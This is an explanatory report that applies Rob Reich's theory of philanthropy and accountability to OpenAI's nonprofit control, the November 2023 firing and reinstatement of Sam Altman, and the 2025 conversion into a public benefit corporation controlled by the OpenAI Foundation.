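# Rob Reich on OpenAI's nonprofit structure, the 2023 board crisis and the for-profit restructuring

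## Who Rob Reich is and how he judges private power used for public ends

Rob Reich is an American political philosopher at Stanford University who studies what part private wealth should play in serving public purposes in a democracy. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit and kept a charity in control after it took investors' money, which makes it an unusually hard case for his theory. Reich appears to have made no public statement on OpenAI's nonprofit structure. This report applies his published work to the company, and he has not endorsed the resulting verdicts.

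Reich taught sixth grade in Houston before going to Stanford, where he completed a doctorate in education and a master's degree in philosophy in 1998. His interest in philanthropy began with schools. According to Worth magazine, he was bothered by private fundraising for the public schools of Palo Alto, the wealthy town next to Stanford, and when he looked up the data, he found that poorer neighbourhoods had nothing like it. He later co-directed Stanford's Center on Philanthropy and Civil Society, and from 2013 to 2019 he served on the board of GiveWell, a nonprofit that evaluates charities for donors. His book *Just Giving* came out in 2018. He has since moved towards technology, and Pinney (2026), in *Professor Rob Reich to serve on Newsom's AI advisory group*, gives his current chair as Social Ethics of Science and Technology. He is not the former US labor secretary Robert Reich, whose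 column *What's the real Frankenstein monster of AI?*, which the Guardian also ran in November 2023, is easy to mistake for his.

### Nonprofits in US law

A nonprofit corporation has no owners. It can run a business, pay its staff well and end the year with a surplus, but nobody may take the surplus as profit. The money has to serve the purpose in the founding documents. Most American universities and hospital systems work this way. Chicago Booth Review's *Profit or Purpose?* (2025) puts nonprofits at roughly 4% of the US economy.

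A charity has no shareholders to hold its directors to account, so the law gives most of that job to the state attorney general. The directors owe their duty to the charitable purpose, and the attorney general can sue to enforce it. Not For Private Gain, a campaign over OpenAI's restructuring, lists this power among the safeguards it wants to keep. Ordinary citizens can seldom sue, even when the charity exists for their benefit. They don't elect the directors either, who at many charities choose their own successors. When reporters asked in November 2023 who could force out OpenAI's board, the lawyer Alexander Reid named only judges and state attorneys general, an answer his firm BakerHostetler (2023) later repeated.

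Public pressure can still matter indirectly. A charitable trust that supports a school in Hershey, Pennsylvania, holds a controlling stake in the Hershey chocolate company. In 2002 the trust's leaders voted to sell the stake because they worried that the school depended too heavily on one firm. Townspeople saw a small, insular group putting their jobs at risk, and campaigned under the slogan "Derail the Sale". The residents had no formal say over the trust, but according to HistPhil (2025), a site on the history of philanthropy, their campaign brought in the state, which had legal power to act.

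### The trouble with large foundations

Reich writes mainly about one part of the nonprofit sector, private foundations. These are charities with a large endowment, typically from one person or family, that mostly pay for other people's work. In a 2019 cover article for the Stanford Social Innovation Review, he counted about 200 in the United States in 1930, with less than $1 billion between them, and nearly 100,000 in 2014, with more than $800 billion.

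Reich argues that a foundation has neither customers nor voters to hold it accountable. A company that sells bad products loses customers, and a politician with unpopular policies can lose the next election. His example in the 2013 Boston Review essay *What Are Foundations For?* was the Gates Foundation, which made $3.4 billion of grants in 2011, or $9.3 million a day. A citizen who disliked the results could not vote out the Gateses. Grant recipients are poorly placed to complain, since they may need more money the next year.

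The problem is worse because a foundation can last forever, following the wishes of a donor long dead, while an elected government's mandate expires. In his 2016 article *Repugnant to the Very Idea of a Democratic Society?*, Reich considers this permanence alongside low accountability and generous tax subsidies, and concludes that foundations give the voices of the rich an institutional form.

The tax subsidy makes a donor's private choice a public question. Suppose two people each give $1,000 to charity and deduct it from their taxable income. The one taxed at 40% saves $400, while the one taxed at 10% saves $100, so the treasury contributes four times as much to the richer donor's chosen cause. The economist Christopher Coyne objected that setting up a foundation is a form of consumption, like buying a fancy car. Reich replied in Boston Review's *Democratic Standards for Philanthropy* that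 Coyne should then call for an end to the tax breaks and for sales tax on new foundations.

Reich once thought equality required charity to go chiefly to the poor. Reich (2018), in *Rob Reich Responds*, a reply to three historians who had reviewed *Just Giving*, explains that he now applies equality to the "voice or input end" of philanthropy, meaning who gets to decide what counts as a public good and with how much help from the state. He would replace the charitable tax deduction with a capped tax credit, and he suggests that a democracy might also give every citizen a grant to spend on civil society. He no longer objects to a donation to an opera house in itself, but he does object to a tax system that gives opera-lovers with high incomes a bigger say.

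### The fight over the Rockefeller charter

*Just Giving* opens with American politicians refusing to take such a gift on trust. In 1910 John D. Rockefeller, the founder of Standard Oil, wanted a foundation that could work across the country and abroad, and his representatives asked Congress for a federal charter in a bill dated 2 March (Rockefeller Archive Center, *Bill S. 6888*, 1910). The timing was poor because the government was pursuing an antitrust case against Standard Oil. *Democracy & Philanthropy* (Abrahamson, Hurst and Shubinski, 2013), a history that the foundation published, reports an estimate that Rockefeller's wealth equalled one sixty-fifth of US gross domestic product, and a rumour that he would endow the foundation with $1 billion, more than that year's federal budget.

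Critics in the debate made two complaints. The first was that the money was tainted, and Theodore Roosevelt held that no amount of charity could make up for misconduct in acquiring such a fortune. Some members of Congress also feared that spending such a large private sum on public policy, beyond the reach of voters, would undermine democracy. In a remark quoted by NonProfit PRO, William Howard Taft's attorney general, George Wickersham, called the plan "an indefinite scheme for perpetuating vast wealth". Reich has sympathy for the first complaint, but his theory mostly answers the second, which would apply even to a fortune acquired without misconduct.

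According to the Rockefeller Foundation's *Beyond Charity*, Rockefeller's advisers agreed to amendments that would have let high public officials veto appointments to the board of trustees and would have limited the foundation's life. RealClearPolicy's *Is Philanthropy Anti-Democratic?* (2018) describes these concessions as a governance role for the public, which is more than most big charities offer now. Congress still refused to incorporate the foundation. After three years, Rockefeller's side gave up on Congress and turned to New York, where the legislature and governor incorporated the foundation on 14 May 1913. The state bill drew little public reaction, according to EBSCO. Rockefeller then gave the foundation $35 million.

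When Congress rejected the federal bill, the amendments that would have put the foundation under partial public control failed with it. The foundation was created anyway, without those federal controls.

Reich draws a fairly modest conclusion from the episode, which is that Americans have not always welcomed the creation of general-purpose foundations and that prominent people were once openly sceptical of them. He calls philanthropy an "artifact of the state". The impulse to give is ancient and universal, but laws and customs determine what form it takes, and a society can change them. The historian Stanley Katz doubts that much can be concluded from the Rockefeller story. In *Philanthropy, Democracy, and the Goose that Laid the Golden Egg* (2018), he points out that other donors did get charters from Congress, and that the source of a charter made no difference to how they gave. This is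 a fair correction to the history, but it weakens Reich's philosophical argument less, since that argument requires only that the terms were once open to negotiation.

### Pluralism and discovery

Reich thinks two arguments can justify foundations, and he does not want to abolish them. Marginal Revolution's *Rob Reich on philanthropy and what foundations are good for* (2013) reproduces both arguments from the *Boston Review* essay.

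The pluralism argument for foundations is that elected officials lean towards funding what the typical voter wants, which leaves minority tastes and unfashionable causes underfunded. Foundations can correct for this "by decentralizing the definition and distribution of public goods", as Reich puts it. He is lukewarm about this defence because millions of ordinary donors could supply the same variety, and the preferences of the very rich are hardly a fair sample of what the majority has overlooked.

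He puts more weight on discovery. Companies need a return within a few years, and politicians need results before the next election. A foundation can pay for a social experiment that may take decades and may well fail, because nobody can punish it for failing. On this argument, the lack of accountability that made foundations suspect is the reason to have them. Reich's example is Andrew Carnegie's funding of public libraries. Carnegie offered matching funds to Pennsylvania towns in the 1890s, and 20 of the 46 local governments he approached said no. This fits Reich's theory well because a rich man paid for the trial and elected bodies decided whether they wanted it.

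Reich attaches several conditions to this defence. The public must eventually judge the experiments, so he accepts foundations that promote new policies if the policies "come to win the approval of citizens and public officials". Foundations must also be willing to fail. He thinks an old foundation with a reputation to protect will avoid risk. This is one reason he favours sunset provisions, which commit a foundation to spend all its money and close. He agrees with the legal philosopher Seana Shiffrin that foundations should not take over the decisions of the groups they fund, for instance by claiming seats on their boards. Finally, foundations must actually carry out the discovery that the defence relies on. Asked in effect whether they do enough of it to earn their subsidies, Reich answered "I don't know" and called for much more scrutiny from the press.

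Reich was less worried about the size of foundations. Some of his critics proposed capping a foundation's assets at $5 billion or $15 billion, but Reich suggested a minimum of $10 million or $50 million, so that foundations would be big enough to have some effect. He called the Gates Foundation's spending of about $3 billion a year "puny" next to the more than $600 billion that American governments spent on schools. That comparison is reassuring only as long as charities stay small relative to markets and governments.

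### Objections

The political theorist Emma Saunders-Hastings's objection goes deepest because she accepts both of Reich's values, pluralism and discovery. In *Democratize Pluralism and Discovery*, her response in Boston Review's 2013 forum, she grants that these values may soften the harm plutocratic institutions do in a democracy, but denies that a democracy needs rich people to provide them. She argues that the state could fund them through grants, with citizen juries or a lottery choosing the winners.

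Reich answered that this sounded much like the existing federal agencies for science and the humanities, and that foundations have two advantages over such agencies. Politicians cannot easily interfere with foundations, whereas the Senate had recently voted to cut off nearly all federal money for political science research. Foundations also cost the public less, since most of their money is private. Both points are sound, but they show only the value of an endowment that politicians cannot raid. Reich also needs to show that the donor, or the donor's chosen trustees, should run it. A citizens' jury in charge of a protected endowment would have the same freedom from elections.

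Other critics denied that foundations are unaccountable. Boston Review's *Money, Power, and Constraint* calls the charge too formalistic, because public opinion informally constrains even federal judges, who also never face election. Larry Kramer, who had just become president of the Hewlett Foundation, told Reich that public scrutiny made him feel accountable in this way. Reich granted that reputation can restrain a foundation but said he did not welcome it, because a foundation anxious about its image will stop taking risks. His position contains a tension, since he faults foundations for answering to nobody but also defends them because this leaves them free to experiment. The two claims are consistent only if outsiders can check what a foundation's purpose is and whether it achieves it, without second-guessing each project.

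The historians questioned how Reich's theory would work in practice. In his review, *Philanthropy, Democratic Scrutiny, and Time* (2018), Benjamin Soskis asked how it would judge particular cases, such as Jeff Bezos's spending on space exploration, and argued that only close attention to the circumstances could settle them. Reich conceded that his book offers no detailed answers about Bezos or any other current donor. Katz found the proposed remedies, including peer review and impact statements, too "tepid" to change how the richest donors behave. He added that the theory hardly applies to donors who bypass foundations, as Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan did when they put their giving into a limited liability company, which forgoes some tax advantages but can keep its affairs private. Reich had raised the same worry at the end of his book and has no full answer to it.

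Katz's point matters for OpenAI because OpenAI was never a grant-making foundation. It began as a charity doing its own research and became a charity in control of a company, so the theory has to be extended to cover it. The reasoning about power without accountability still applies. Reich himself claims only that a political theory offers "a framework for understanding the most important questions to ask".

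That reasoning comes down to four questions about any powerful charity, though Reich does not list them himself. Who can remove its leaders, if neither customers nor voters can? Who can see its decisions, and the reasons for them, early enough to object? Who benefits from what it does, including donors, managers and business partners as well as the people in its mission statement? And what does the public get in return for the charity's legal and tax privileges, beyond what markets and governments would have supplied?

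## The capped-profit structure and the board crisis of November 2023

### A charity in control of a company

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab, promising to develop AI "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Musk, an important early donor, left the board in 2018. By then, according to KQED, OpenAI's leaders had realised how much computing power advanced AI would need and how much that would cost. In 2019 they set up a company that could take investors' money but was controlled by the nonprofit's board.

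The charity's purpose was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can outperform people at most valuable work, benefits all of humanity. The company had to serve the same purpose. *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* (Weiss, 2026) identifies the terms that distinguished OpenAI from an ordinary Silicon Valley start-up: the nonprofit parent had undisputed control, managers had to put safety before profit, and investors and employees could earn only a limited return. OpenAI warned investors to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation".

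OpenAI capped each investor's return at a multiple of the amount invested. The multiple was 100 for the first investors, so someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. If that stake would otherwise have earned $3 billion, the remaining $2 billion would go to the nonprofit. The cap did little to reduce everyday commercial pressure, because an investor who turned $10 million into $50 million, a good result by ordinary standards, lost nothing to it. Its purpose was to stop a few shareholders from keeping the proceeds if AGI made the company extremely profitable.

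OpenAI said in 2019 that it expected to set lower multiples for later investors. But the Economist reported in 2023 that the company had changed the terms so that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate, a $1 billion cap would double in about four years and pass $6 billion after ten. Few investments grow that fast for long, so the cap was already unlikely to limit a long-term investor's returns before the restructuring abolished it.

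The nonprofit's directors controlled the company, and a majority of them could add or remove board members. *Non-profit motives*, a magazine article published in the aftermath of the crisis, described the board as "answerable only to itself". The directors had no duty to protect investors' returns, and Microsoft had no board seat despite having committed $13 billion by 2023. Confino (2023) pointed out in *OpenAI’s ‘unusual’ board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission* that the directors could dismiss the chief executive without the consent of Microsoft or any other investor. Altman had presented this power as a safeguard. Earlier in 2023, he said that the board could fire him and that this was important, a remark the podcast 80,000 Hours later revisited.

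### Five days in November

The board shrank to six directors during 2023. Loeber, in *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, records three departures between January and July: the investor Reid Hoffman, the technology executive Shivon Zilis and the former congressman Will Hurd. Any four of the remaining directors made a majority and could act for the board. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ran the company, and Ilya Sutskever was its chief scientist. The other three came from outside the company: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora, the AI safety researcher Helen Toner and the robotics engineer Tasha McCauley.

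On Friday 17 November 2023, Sutskever and the three outside directors met without Brockman and fired Altman. They also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned from the company that day. The only reason in OpenAI's statement, which Tsai (2023) quoted as the news broke, was that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". The directors offered no examples. When employees asked Sutskever whether this was a coup, he said the board was doing its duty to the nonprofit's mission.

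Investors spent the weekend trying to get Altman back. The talks failed on Sunday night, and the directors appointed Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch, as interim chief executive. He replaced Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, whom they had appointed to the same job two days earlier. Microsoft then announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to start a new AI team.

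By Monday most of the staff had turned against the board. Eventually 702 of the 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman, and they had somewhere to go because Microsoft had offered them jobs. Murati signed (LegalTech News, 2024), as did Sutskever, who said he regretted his part in the firing. In the letter, the employees complained that the directors had never produced evidence for their allegations, and accused them of telling executives that the destruction of the company could be "consistent with the mission".

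The two sides reached an agreement late on 21 November. Altman returned as chief executive, and D'Angelo was the only director to keep his seat. Bret Taylor, the former co-chief executive of Salesforce, became chairman, and the former treasury secretary Larry Summers joined the board. The company formally confirmed the arrangement on 29 November and gave Microsoft a non-voting observer seat on the board, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reinstates Altman as CEO with changes to the governing board* (2023).

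### Why the directors fired Altman

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, and OpenAI published a summary of the findings on 8 March 2024. The firm concluded that trust between Altman and the old board had broken down, and that the directors had not acted out of concern about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It found that they had the discretion to fire him, but that his conduct had not required it. It also criticised them for acting quickly, without a full inquiry or advance notice to important stakeholders, and for giving Altman no chance to respond. Altman rejoined the board on the day the summary was published, and three new directors joined, including Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former chief executive of the Gates Foundation.

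OpenAI never released the full report, so outsiders could not check its findings, and the directors who commissioned it held their seats because of the deal that brought Altman back. Neither fact makes the findings wrong. Trust and safety are also harder to separate than the summary implies. Part-time directors learn about a lab's safety practices largely from its chief executive, so if they can't rely on what he tells them, they can't supervise safety either. Toner made roughly this complaint on a podcast in May 2024, saying that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about safety processes and that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter.

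Several participants later testified under oath in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. In an October 2025 deposition, Sutskever described a 52-page memo he had sent to the outside directors before the vote, in which he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Most of the screenshots in it had come from Murati. Sutskever also testified that he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year and had been waiting until the majority of the board was not obviously friendly to Altman. The departures of Hoffman, Zilis and Hurd gave him that majority.

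At the trial in May 2026, Altman testified more about the settlement than about the accusations. According to KQED, he said he had first proposed replacing the whole board with four people, including himself. Altman, whom the directors had dismissed, was thus negotiating over who would supervise him next. The jury did not decide whether OpenAI had kept to its purpose, the Daily Journal reported, because it found that Musk had sued too late.

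### What the law asked of the directors

The legal scholar Rose Chan Loui said in a late 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Rose Chan Loui on OpenAI’s gambit to ditch its nonprofit*, that the law obliged the directors to do whatever they could to pursue the charitable purpose.

The directors could therefore dismiss Altman even if it cost investors billions of dollars, provided they honestly believed that this served the nonprofit's purpose. Their reported remark about destroying the company was a terrible political move, but it was legally defensible because a charity may close a subsidiary that works against its mission.

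But the same duty did not require the directors to hold out. If 700 people had moved to Microsoft, the directors would have kept control of an almost empty company while the research continued inside a firm with no charitable purpose. They could reasonably conclude that giving in would do less damage to the mission. The law is stricter about procedure than about such judgments, and it requires directors to inform themselves properly before a major decision. WilmerHale's criticism of the missing inquiry therefore matters more than its view that Altman's conduct did not require dismissal.

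Chan Loui had studied the crisis with her UCLA colleagues Ellen Aprill and Jill Horwitz in *Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries* (2024). They concluded, in a passage 80,000 Hours quoted, that protecting the charitable interests would be a "heroic task". If a legal structure is that hard to enforce, it is weak even if every clause is valid.

### Reich's questions

Reich has been publicly silent on OpenAI's structure, with one partial exception. He appeared on the podcast Pretrained after he left the US AI Safety Institute in January 2025. The institute was a small government team that tested advanced AI models. The hosts write in the show notes that he "unpacks the corporate-form gymnastics behind OpenAI's restructuring", but their description doesn't include his conclusions. He seems to have made no public comment on the firing in November 2023.

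A talk he gave in March 2025, *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance* (Reich, 2025), does bear on it. He called AI an immature profession and compared it with biomedical research, where informal norms have force. When a Chinese scientist used gene editing on human twins, journals and conferences shut him out. Reich asked his audience to name an AI developer who had faced similar consequences for breaking a professional norm but no law, and said, "I'm waiting for an answer to that question."

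Reich did not mention Altman, who came close to being that answer for five days. The directors fired him after accusing him of a lack of candour, not of a crime, and his colleagues forced them to reinstate him. The parallel is imperfect, since the biologists knew what their colleague had done, while most of OpenAI's staff had no evidence to judge. But it shows how little an AI lab's board can count on professional opinion for support.

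Legally, OpenAI's directors were as hard to remove as the foundation trustees Reich criticises, and no court or attorney general forced them out. Yet employees, investors and a supplier of computing power replaced most of the board in less than a week, though none of them had legal authority over it.

A foundation like Rockefeller's has its endowment in the bank and can ignore outside pressure, whereas OpenAI's charity had a claim on profits that did not yet exist and depended on others for nearly everything in the meantime. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity* noted that Microsoft had handed over only a fraction of its latest $10 billion investment, much of it as credits for its own cloud computers. Employees also had a stake, because the firing put at risk an upcoming sale of their shares at a price that valued the company at more than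 $80 billion.

The directors became accountable in the sense that others could demand reasons from them and impose consequences. But Reich is concerned with accountability to the public, which took no part in the negotiations, and nobody there represented the people the charity exists to benefit. The directors made this worse by keeping their reasons to themselves, so outsiders who might have supported them had no reasons to defend.

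### Who or what failed

Many commentators blamed the structure but disagreed about what was wrong with it. *Non-profit motives* argued that the directors had too much power and warned that their successors would have the same unchecked authority. It quoted an AI investor who said the structure "defies corporate physics". The Scientific American opinion piece argued that the board had too little power, and that rich people had "defanged" a nonprofit because they disliked a personnel decision. Both complaints are partly right, since the directors had unlimited authority to make the decision but almost no capacity to carry it out.

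Emilie Aguirre, a Duke law professor who studies companies with a social purpose, said in Advisor Perspectives' *OpenAI Exposes the Clash of Governing Money and Mission* (2023) that nobody had yet found a reliable way to govern such companies. If so, OpenAI's failure is weak evidence against the nonprofit form in particular, because the alternatives had no better record.

Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*, written within days of the firing, put more of the blame on the people involved. It argued that the board had botched its role, but that this was no reason to condemn nonprofit governance in general. Plenty of evidence supports its criticism of the board. The directors chose an interim chief executive who turned against them within three days. They gave Microsoft almost no warning and the staff no explanation. WilmerHale found that the board had not expected the firing to destabilise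 the company.

Platformer later asked, in *We finally know why Sam Altman was fired from OpenAI*, whether it would have mattered if people had known the reasons at the time. The best evidence that it would not have comes from Sutskever and Murati. He wrote the memo and she supplied much of the material, so they knew the case against Altman as well as anyone, yet both signed the letter demanding his return. But they signed when the company already seemed about to collapse. If the directors had published their evidence on the Friday, before Microsoft made its offer, fewer people might have joined the revolt. A good explanation would probably have improved the board's odds, but it would not have removed the employees' financial stake or Microsoft's ability to hire them all.

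Others thought the structure had worked until stronger forces overrode it. Gray (2023), in *Should OpenAI's board have fired Sam Altman?*, argued that it was good for a technology company's board to have such a power, regardless of how this board had used it. Mollman (2023), in *OpenAI investors’ race to reinstate Sam Altman*, reported that the AI researcher Gary Marcus was alarmed by how easily investors could overpower the directors and told readers he felt sick to his stomach. The Harvard Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law* attributes the reversal to Microsoft, which was both an investor and a supplier, and to a workforce that OpenAI could not replace.

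This last account fits the events best, although it understates the flaws in the design. The founders had guarded against investors outvoting the charity, and that protection held, since Microsoft never got a vote. But they had no protection against investors and staff leaving and taking the work with them, and better boardroom rules would not have provided it. Fan and Nguyen's *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* discusses a mandatory board committee on security and safety for AI start-ups, which might have given OpenAI's directors better information and a more careful process. OpenAI would still have relied on Microsoft's computers and on employees who wanted Altman back.

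## The restructuring: what the charity gave up and what it received

After the November 2023 crisis, OpenAI's nonprofit still had legal control of the company, though investors and staff had shown how hard it was to use that control against them. In December 2024, OpenAI proposed ending the nonprofit's control.

### The first plan

Under the December plan, OpenAI's capped-profit company would become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside shareholders' returns. The new corporation would run the whole business. The nonprofit would receive shares in it, at a value set by independent financial advisers, and would hire its own staff to do charitable work in areas such as health care, education and science.

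OpenAI justified the restructuring mainly by its need for capital. Its nonprofit had raised $130.5 million in donations, but building advanced AI cost billions. Not For Private Gain (2025), an open letter against the plan, quotes a court filing in which OpenAI said that all its significant competitors could offer ordinary shares to investors and employees. Some of OpenAI's investors had insisted on terms that would let them withhold promised money, or reclaim their investment with interest, if the company failed to simplify its capital structure. OpenAI also argued that the charity would benefit, because the shares it received would make it "one of the best resourced non-profits in history".

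The letter went to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, Rob Bonta and Kathleen Jennings, in April 2025. Its signers included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the economists Joseph Stiglitz and Oliver Hart, and several former OpenAI employees. They argued that no price could compensate the charity for losing control, because its specific purpose was to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and grants for health care and schools, however useful, would serve a different purpose. They compared the situation to a nonprofit for the safe development of nuclear technology selling its control over the Manhattan Project in 1943 to pursue other good causes. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Conversion Sheds Nonprofit Purpose Without Justification* (2025) had argued in February that OpenAI could legally abandon its nonprofit purposes only under specific conditions, which probably did not exist.

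The signers also asked why simpler shares required ending the charity's control. Investors had complained about the profit caps, which were a separate matter. OpenAI had said that its board could not directly consider the interests of those who financed the mission. The signers replied that the board was already free to consider them whenever doing so helped the mission.

Later events support the critics on this point. OpenAI eventually removed the caps but left the charity with the power to choose the company's directors. In March 2026, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), the company raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. Investors were evidently willing to accept a charity at the top, although its powers were much narrower by then.

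Reich did not sign the April letter. A second open letter, which asked OpenAI for more transparency, drew more than 100 signatures that August. The signatories named first in the announcement by Encode (2025), an AI policy group, included Hinton, the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig and the actor Stephen Fry, but not Reich. His appearance on the Pretrained podcast is his only known discussion of the conversion.

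### The reversal

On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. It also made clear that the profit caps would go.

Critics were wary. Rose Chan Loui discussed the news in 80,000 Hours' *Did OpenAI give up, or is this just a new trap?*, and Tyler Whitmer, who co-wrote the April letter, warned in 80,000 Hours' *Don’t believe OpenAI’s “nonprofit” spin* against taking the promise at face value. A charity has much less control over a company if it only picks the directors than if it manages the company itself, because those directors also owe duties to shareholders. The May announcement allowed either arrangement, and the attorneys general spent part of 2025 deciding what they would accept.

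### The October settlement

OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025, and the nonprofit was renamed the OpenAI Foundation. The company had made 20 concessions to the two attorneys general, who agreed in return not to object. Bonta's office set out the concessions in a memorandum of understanding, and Jennings's office did so in a matching statement. The table below follows the comparison in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025).

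| | Old structure (2019–2025) | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Charity manages the company | Charity has only a minority shareholder's vote | Charity appoints and can remove directors, and has approval rights over safety and security decisions |
| Duty to the mission | Mission comes before profit | At best, directors balance the two | Mission alone on safety and security; a balance elsewhere |
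| Profit caps | Yes, with the excess going to the charity | No mention | None |
| Charity's stake | About 2% (2023 reports), plus everything above the caps | About $30 billion, or 9–19% (2025 reports) | 26%, or about $130 billion, plus a warrant for more shares |
| Ownership of AGI | Reserved for the charity to govern | Company, by default | Company |
| Philanthropy | Few grants | Health care, education and science | $25 billion for health and "AI resilience", with no timetable |

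The critics did not win back the profit caps or the charity's ownership of AGI. Under the old terms, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI, so the charity could have decided not to sell it at all. That exclusion no longer applies. Not For Private Gain called the loss of AGI governance "poignant", but acknowledged that investors in a future stock market listing would have been unlikely to accept a company whose most valuable product belonged to a charity.

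### How control works now

The Foundation's power over the company comes from a special class of shares called Class N, which gives it the sole right to appoint directors and the right to remove them. The right to appoint does not depend on how much of the company the Foundation owns, so it could sell half its ordinary shares and still choose the whole board.

Other shareholders can also remove directors, but only by a two-thirds vote, and no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. Because the Foundation holds 26% of the ordinary shares, removing a director it supports would require the votes of about 90% of the remaining shares. The Foundation would then choose the replacement.

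Class N shares protect whoever runs the Foundation, whether or not they put the mission first. Not For Private Gain cites a February 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI was considering special voting powers for the nonprofit as a defence against a hostile takeover by Musk. If the Foundation's directors cared mainly about the company, the shares would strengthen them against other investors without benefiting the public. All but one of the directors also sat on the company's board when the deal closed.

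The Foundation also has a Safety and Security Committee, made up of its directors, which oversees how the company develops and releases AI models. The committee can demand extra precautions or halt a release, even when the release is within the company's own risk thresholds. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits only on the Foundation's board but may observe the company's board meetings. On safety and security questions, the company's own directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. On other questions, they balance the mission against profit, as the directors of any public benefit corporation do.

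Much therefore depends on what counts as a safety or security question. Releasing a dangerous model clearly counts, but lobbying against an AI safety law may not, even though the company's commercial interests could easily conflict with its mission there. The committee's powers are based partly on a September 2024 board document that OpenAI has never published, so outsiders can't easily tell how far those powers extend.

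Much of the rest of the California agreement helps the attorney general monitor OpenAI. Senior company executives must be available to meet his office at least quarterly, and members of a Foundation board committee twice a year. The company must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. The Foundation must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change in the company's mission or a cut in its own Class N rights, and he can hire experts at OpenAI's expense to assess the proposal.

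The conditions also require the company to give the Foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge. A majority of the company's directors must be independent, although the company's board decides who qualifies. Within a year of the restructuring, at least one director besides Kolter had to serve only on the Foundation's board. Both organisations must keep their headquarters in California.

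The deal lets Bonta act on a breach of a specific condition, which is easier to prove than a general failure of directors' duties. But he also lost some power, because he regulates charities and the charity now controls less of the business.

The company also adopted OpenAI's Charter, in which OpenAI promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that comes close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. An attorney in Jennings's office called the Charter a key concession. But OpenAI left the promise out of the company's certificate of incorporation, where it would have been legally binding.

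A scholar of nonprofit accountability, writing for The Fletcher School, noticed that OpenAI had dropped the word "safely" from the mission statement in its tax form for 2024. The change may well reflect the company's priorities, but it got more attention than it deserved, because the charity's legal purpose, which the attorneys general enforce, stayed the same.

### Whether the exchange was fair

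In financial terms, the charity gave up its claim to profits above the caps and got a much larger share of the profits below them. Whether this was a good exchange depends on how rich OpenAI becomes.

Suppose the old caps had allowed investors and employees a total of $1 trillion, and the charity was entitled to 2% of payouts up to that point and everything after it. If OpenAI paid out $500 billion, the charity would have received $10 billion under the old terms and would get $130 billion under the new ones. If it paid out $5 trillion, the charity would have received about $4 trillion under the old terms and would get $1.3 trillion now. These invented figures leave out the warrant and any later dilution, but they show that the charity does far better under the new terms if OpenAI is a very successful company, and far worse if AGI produces the extraordinary wealth that the caps were designed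 for. OpenAI took that second possibility seriously in 2019, when it said it expected success to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe investors and staff.

By 2025 the old claim was also worth less than it looked, because the caps were due to rise by 20% a year. The warrant may restore part of what the charity lost. It entitles the Foundation to extra shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years, or about 17% a year. OpenAI has not disclosed the number of shares or the full details of the old caps, so outsiders cannot calculate how much of the loss the warrant would restore. Not For Private Gain also raises the concern that the warrant's deadline gives the Foundation, which can halt an unsafe release, a financial reason to want fast growth.

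None of this puts a price on the charity's control of OpenAI. OpenAI had described the original plan as an exchange of the charity's economic interest for shares, and the April letter pointed out that this gave the charity nothing for losing its power over the company. The October deal reduced this problem by letting the charity keep some of that power, but it included no identifiable payment for the rest.

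The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that the restructuring reminded some nonprofit leaders of earlier battles over nonprofit conversions in California's health-care sector. The comparison helps explain why critics cared so much about control. When a charitable hospital becomes a business, a well-funded foundation can at least pay for medical care elsewhere. The OpenAI Foundation can't use its grants to buy control of another leading AI lab, so money is a poor substitute for the control it gave up.

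### The Foundation's money

The Foundation's first tax filing since the restructuring values its holdings at $167 billion at the end of 2025. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), quoting the New York Times, divides this into $140.2 billion of equity and $26.8 billion of rights to further shares. The total makes it the largest charity in the United States by assets, ahead of Harvard University and the Gates Foundation. In 2025 it gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations, roughly 0.025% of its year-end holdings.

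That ratio is a harsh measure of the Foundation's first year, because the Foundation held the new stake for only nine weeks of 2025. It started the year with about $14 million on hand and made grants worth nearly three times that amount.

US law generally requires private foundations, such as the Gates Foundation, to pay out about 5% of their assets each year. The OpenAI Foundation is exempt because it counts as a public charity. If the rule applied, 5% of $167 billion would be $8.35 billion a year, or about $1.5 billion for nine weeks. The annual figure is well over twice the Gates Foundation's roughly $3 billion in yearly spending, which Reich once called "puny" compared with public spending on schools.

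The Foundation has given more in 2026. In March it announced plans to spend at least $1 billion over the following year. By early December it had approved $1 billion in grant commitments over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese report on the filing. The $1 billion is a large sum for an organisation that made its first full-time hires in March, but it is about 0.6% of the assets in the filing. At $1 billion a year, the Foundation would take 25 years to spend the $25 billion that OpenAI announced in October 2025.

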